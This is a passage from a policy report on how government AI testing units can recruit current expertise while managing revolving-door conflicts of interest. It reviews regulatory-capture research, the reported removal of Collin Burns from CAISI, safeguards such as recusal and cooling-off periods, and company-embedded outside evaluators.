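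The Institute bases its case on interviews, legal analysis and hypothetical emergencies, not on results from an existing AI reserve. The government could test the idea with a small trial. It could give security clearance to 20 people, call them in without warning and record how many arrived within three days, then have them investigate a model with a hidden fault alongside its permanent testers. The trial would also show whether the permanent testers learned anything from the visitors. A reserve that met only in emergencies could not be relied on to provide that learning.

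## The revolving door between government and AI companies

Secondments, fixed terms and reserves bring in people whose knowledge is current because they recently worked elsewhere. Model testers often come from companies whose models they will now test, and they may hope to work for such a company again afterwards. This movement between a public body and the companies it oversees or tests is called the revolving door. It is probably the fastest way to bring knowledge of the newest models into government, but it can also bias how staff use that knowledge.

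Stopping the movement of staff between government and AI companies would not end the companies' influence. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites the argument that agencies without enough expertise have to turn to experts in the industry they regulate. Dickinson treats this as a reason to write fewer laws about technology, but that doesn't help a government unit that tests models and writes no laws. If the unit hired nobody with company experience, it would have to ask the companies how their models work.

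### How a move could distort judgement

The worry about the revolving door is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets a public body to serve its interests ahead of the public's. The usual starting point is a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, separates capture through money and jobs from two less obvious kinds. In cultural capture, officials come to see people in the industry as part of their own group, defer to their status or feel loyal to them. In information capture, officials depend on what the companies choose to tell them.

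A tester who came from an AI company might judge its models too leniently out of loyalty, or because she still owns its shares. She could also be too hard on its rivals, since reporting that a rival's model is dangerous would help her old employer. A tester who hopes to join a company may be lenient to avoid annoying the people who will read her application.

Shared assumptions are harder to detect than favouritism because they involve no favour to anyone. If everyone at an official's former company believed that a certain training method made models safe, she may never think to test whether it does, while a colleague from a university might test it in their first week.

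When government testers join an AI company, their confidential knowledge can do harm. They have seen unreleased models from several competing developers, so they could tell their new employer where a competitor's safeguards are weak. They might also know their former institute's private test questions. If the company trained a model on those questions, even by accident, the institute would have to replace the test.

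Economists have also predicted the opposite. Companies want to hire former officials who are good at their work, and an official can best prove that she is by doing her government job well. For an enforcement lawyer, this means winning cases against companies, so the prospect of a private job would make her stricter. It would also give her a reason to keep her knowledge current while she is still in government.

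### Evidence from other public bodies

The best support for this second view comes from *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015). It followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. On the whole, lawyers who later left for private law firms achieved tougher results, whereas their results should have been weaker if they had gone easy on companies to please future employers. There were, however, signs of leniency in parts of the sample.

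Using US patent office records, Tabakovic and Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. Much of this leniency extended to other firms where the examiners might plausibly have found work, and it was greatest in years when the firms were hiring. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less, which suggests that the extra patents were of lower quality.

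Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used public CVs to trace the careers of American federal and state bank regulators. More regulators left for private jobs when banking was booming. Movement in both directions was also higher in periods of intense enforcement, which doesn't fit the idea that regulators simply trade leniency for jobs. Lucca and colleagues favoured a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which officials have a reason to prefer complicated rules because banks will later pay them for what they have learned about those rules. Shive and Forster (2017) found that financial firms became less risky after hiring former regulators, as one would expect if the firms wanted expertise in managing risk rather than to reward past favours.

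These results conflict less than they seem, because the researchers measured different things. Shive and Forster's main result is about what firms did after hiring a former official, who could have been lenient toward the firm beforehand and still have made it safer afterward. Lucca and colleagues compared flows of workers with enforcement at the state level, which can't show how one official treated a particular bank. Only the studies of lawyers and patent examiners link individuals' careers to their decisions.

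Securities lawyers and patent examiners differ in how much of their work future employers can see. A securities lawyer works on a few prominent cases, and a private firm can see how well she fought them. An examiner decides many applications that few outsiders read, so rejecting one does little for her reputation, while granting one directly benefits the firm that filed it. The examiner comparison is also stronger evidence that future jobs affect decisions. Good lawyers may win more cases and get more job offers even if they never think about their next job, so the SEC result doesn't show that ambition made them stricter. Skill doesn't as easily explain why an examiner would be more generous to her future employer than to other firms.

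The timing of a departure may matter too. According to von Knebel, some studies find that industry often prefers to hire tougher-than-average regulators, while other evidence suggests that commissioners who later take industry jobs become more supportive of industry in their final year in office. Both could be true if officials build a reputation for toughness early and become careful once they start looking for a job.

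### Testers who can't punish anyone

Testers at the British and American institutes can't fine a company or stop a release, so they have less to offer a future employer than a patent examiner does. But a company can still cite a favourable report, and officials may rely on it when deciding how to treat a model. In the European Union, a lenient assessment could also spare a company an investigation and a fine.

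The two theories probably apply to different parts of a tester's work. Finding a universal jailbreak is a visible success that a developer may credit in its own documents, and AI companies hire for that skill. A tester who wants a job at one of them therefore has good reason to attack its safeguards hard. Capability tests are more like patent decisions. If a tester sets a low token budget or stops improving the harness too early, the model looks less dangerous, and a reader can't tell whether the result reflects the model's limits, an honest mistake or a wish to please a possible employer. A tester could also soften the wording of a report without readers being able to tell why.

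The job market makes the tester's position closer to the examiner's than to the SEC lawyer's. An SEC lawyer can choose from many firms, but a tester who wants to keep working on frontier models has only a handful of possible employers outside government. Most of them pay far better than government does, and she may have tested all of their models. This gives her little reason to favour one company over another unless she already has an offer, but it could make her reluctant to offend any of them.

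The unit could copy Tabakovic and Wollmann's method by comparing each departing tester's past results for her new employer with her results for other companies. Collecting enough data would take years. Suppose ten testers leave for AI companies in a year, and each has two pass-or-fail results on her future employer's models and four on other companies' models. If half of all results are passes, the gap between the two groups would have to reach about 27 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so a smaller but still serious bias could go undetected.

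### Influence and movement in AI

Research on industry influence in AI policy began with interviews. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts on American AI policy how companies could capture it. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials discuss, and 13 described advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, nine mentioned control of information, and seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status people in the industry. The revolving door was not among the most common answers. The interviews record what a small group believed more than two years ago, before American institutes had much influence. They can't show how often these forms of influence worked.

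Von Knebel adds that only four of the 52 members of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI were ethicists, and that the group removed proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens. Companies gained this influence through seats on the advisory group, without anyone changing jobs. Von Knebel also argues that regulators short of staff and money depend more on the companies they regulate. If so, a unit that refuses to hire from industry and can't afford to train its own experts may be easier to capture than one that hires from industry and manages the conflicts of interest.

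People have moved in both directions. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he led CAISI's work on AI safety. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that Dean Ball went the other way. He advised the White House on emerging technology for much of 2025, spent time at a think tank, and in June 2026 announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. Ball worked on policy and did not test models, so he probably took with him knowledge of how the administration makes decisions. These moves became news because the people were prominent, and nobody publishes a count of how many ordinary testers have made similar ones.

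Government staff can also have ties to AI companies through funders. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes how Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some people called this a conflict of interest. The connection doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's views, since people who worry about AI risk may fund, work for and agree with the same organisations. But a rule that allows an agency to borrow staff from nonprofits and not from companies doesn't prevent such indirect ties.

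People who call for more hiring from industry can have an interest in the result. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* calls on agencies to recruit computer scientists and engineers from companies, universities and elsewhere. It was written by John Nay and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, who both work for the company Norm Ai. They expect agencies with more technical staff to become more comfortable changing rules to accommodate AI. They may be right that ignorance makes regulators too cautious, but an agency should also want experts who can tell it when a rule needs to be stricter.

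### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the US government chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, but then gave the job to Chris Fall. Accounts of what happened differ. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into his tenure, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

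The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had selected Fall while Burns was still in the process of joining. A department official thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The two accounts are compatible on timing, because someone four days into a job is usually still completing paperwork. They differ on who made the decision, and the department gave no real reason for it.

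In August the congressman Ro Khanna asked the commerce secretary to reply by 1 September with a justification for Burns's removal. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer. His letter also cites public reporting that the White House had ousted Fall, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the department confirmed that Fall had resigned, so the letter is not a fully reliable source for the facts.

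Burns had a conflict of interest. His LinkedIn profile showed that he had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, and CAISI tested Anthropic's models. Recusal (staying out of matters that involve a conflict) is also harder for a director than for a tester, because a director decides which models to test first and negotiates with every company. A decision about OpenAI may therefore affect Anthropic too.

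Still, the reported reasons fit a political dispute better than a concern about impartial testing. Anthropic and the administration were in court over the limits the company had set on the Pentagon's use of its models. Christiano worked at CAISI despite his past at OpenAI, and none of the accounts describes Burns favouring Anthropic. Burns's employer was public knowledge, so an ordinary ethics check before the appointment could have settled whether he should take the job and which decisions he would have to leave to others.

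Fall had less of a conflict of interest. He had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science. In exchange, CAISI gave up recent experience inside a frontier company. The greater harm may be to recruitment, because engineers who leave such companies for government now have to consider that they could be out within a week because of where they used to work, though nobody has shown that this has deterred candidates.

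### Safeguards and what they cost

Selling shares removes the simplest conflict of interest. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in particular matters that affect their own finances, so a tester who owns shares in an AI company generally has to sell them, get a waiver or avoid working on that company's models. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell at short notice. In September 2026, Anthropic planned to go public later that year at a target valuation of $2 trillion, while OpenAI's chief executive said he would delay his company's offering, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*.

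Selling her shares can cost her more than taking the lower salary. If she sells $1 million of shares and the price rises by half during a two-year term, she gives up a gain of $500,000 before tax. That is more than the base pay the best-paid engineer in the earlier comparison would lose over two years at UK AISI. Selling also doesn't remove the influence of friendships, shared assumptions or the hope of going back.

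Recusal lets the unit use a new recruit's knowledge from her first day in its work on every company except her former employer. However, the person who knows a model best can't help to test it. She could still explain to colleagues how such models work in general, although it is hard to enforce the line between general advice and help with a particular test. Recusal also doesn't prevent her from being harsh on her former employer's rivals. A second tester from a different background could check her results on those companies.

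A cooling-off period makes people wait before they take certain jobs or handle certain matters. When the wait comes before joining government, how much value a person's knowledge loses depends on how fast it ages. If the half-life is 18 months, a two-year wait is 1.33 half-lives, and the perishable part of that knowledge falls to 2^(−1.33), or about 40%, of its original value. The table assumes that the person learns nothing new during the wait.

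| Wait before joining government | Left if nothing is durable | Left if half is durable |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 79% | 90% |
| 1 year | 63% | 81% |
| 2 years | 40% | 70% |

For perishable knowledge, recusal is usually better than a waiting period. Suppose an engineer with no durable knowledge serves for two years and is useful from the start. If she starts immediately, she has on average 65% of her original knowledge during her term. If she waits two years first, the average is 26%. If she starts immediately but recusal keeps her out of a third of the tests, the unit gets the equivalent of 44%. Waiting is better only if recusal would exclude her from more than 60% of the work.

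If half of her knowledge is durable, the break-even point falls to 24%, so waiting is better than recusing her from a third of the tests. A cooling-off period therefore makes more sense for a statistician than for someone hired to build harnesses for this year's agents. Even then, the unit has to manage without her for two years. She would lose less of her expertise if she spent the wait at a university or an independent testing organisation, because she could continue to work on current models.

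By contrast, a wait after she leaves government begins when the institute has already benefited from her knowledge, and it reduces what her next employer can gain from its competitors' secrets. On the same assumptions, a one-year wait removes 37% of the value of perishable secrets and a two-year wait removes 60%. But a private test question may stay useful for as long as the institute uses the test, so the institute should replace some of its questions whenever someone who knows them leaves for a developer.

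Von Knebel warns that such rules make it harder to recruit good people because they limit future careers. A government could pay former staff while they wait, but six months of full pay after a two-year appointment would raise the salary cost of that appointment by a quarter. A narrower rule would cost less and address much of the conflict of interest. It could let a tester join a company immediately but bar her for a year from that company's dealings with her old institute. It could also require her to stop testing a company's models as soon as she starts to discuss a job there, which would address the reported leniency in the final year.

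A public register would list each tester's previous employers, financial interests, recusals and next job. It would cost little and give researchers the data they lack on how many testers move and whether their results differ. Some staff could object to the loss of privacy, and a list of people who handle classified tests would interest foreign intelligence services. The institute could publish totals for those staff instead. Registers should also cover organisations. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

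Nuclear regulators also try to keep staff from growing too close to the people they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and normally limits each inspector's stay at one site to seven years. An AI institute would need a much shorter limit, since a tester could see several generations of one company's models within two years. After each move, the tester would need time to learn another developer's interfaces and find out whom to ask for help. Rotation discourages loyalty to a single company but does little to prevent loyalty to the industry as a whole.

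Some recruits bring recent technical experience without these conflicts. In September 2025, UK AISI appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. But governments have few such people, and such people may know more about using AI for intelligence than about how companies train frontier models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A new kind of outside evaluator will face most of these conflicts at once. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access to its systems as employees. They would examine models during training, report incidents and check whether staff followed safety practices, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six companies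 signed a voluntary document with President Trump that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

The pledge could give outsiders more current knowledge than any government tester has. An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop over months, while UK AISI usually receives a nearly finished one. The companies also have commercial reasons to make the offer. An analyst told TheWrap that investors in Anthropic were being asked to pay for its reputation for safety. These commercial motives are a reason to settle the terms before the evaluators start, though not to refuse the access.

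By October the companies had not settled who would pay the evaluators, how much the evaluators would be allowed to see, or whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Most evaluators work for small nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research. A company that pays its evaluators directly can replace any who cause trouble. The sums are modest, since ten people at the top of METR's pay range would cost $3.4 million a year. Companies could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluators.

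Money would still have some influence under a common fund. Drug companies' fees finance much of the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines, and von Knebel links this arrangement to faster approvals and more withdrawals of drugs from the market. The brief doesn't show that the fees caused the withdrawals, since faster reviews could have had that effect whoever paid for them. A safer way to fund evaluators would be a fixed contribution that didn't depend on how quickly they finished or whether a company released its model.

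Evaluators also need company staff who will speak to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to embedding assessors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A contract could prevent such disputes by stating what employees may tell evaluators without asking a manager.

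The current science of AI testing leaves a lot of room for bias. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the setting of the test. When two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions, one who is friendly to the company can choose the milder conclusion without thinking she has done anything wrong. To limit this bias, two evaluators from different organisations could write their assessments separately before comparing them.

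Embedded evaluators would be especially exposed to cultural capture, because they would work beside the people whose decisions they judge. Rotating them between companies is the obvious remedy, but an evaluator who moved straight from Anthropic to OpenAI would bring knowledge of one company's training methods to its closest competitor, a problem nuclear inspectors hardly face. She could return to her own organisation for a time between placements. If she needs three months to learn a company's internal systems, that would take up a quarter of a one-year placement or an eighth of a two-year placement.

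The restrictions on her next job could be stricter than those on a government tester, since she would know more. A two-year ban on working for the company she evaluated would remove any hope of a job offer there soon, and a ban on joining its rivals would protect its secrets. Together, the two bans could exclude her from most of the jobs she is qualified for, so few people might apply for her role unless the evaluating organisation could offer a long career.

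Congress could set some of these terms. Transformer describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would have licensed the organisations that audit AI companies. Developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor, but not to follow its recommendations. The licence could include rules on shareholdings, recusal and later employment. The government staff overseeing the auditors might also want to work for them later.

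A former embedded evaluator could be a better recruit for a government unit than someone straight from a company, because she would know how developers train their current models without having owned their shares or reported to their managers. If she worked for a nonprofit such as METR, the American institute could probably borrow her without imposing a two-year wait. But she could share what she had learned only if her agreement with the company allowed it, so the government has an interest in the terms of these agreements even though it is not a party to them.
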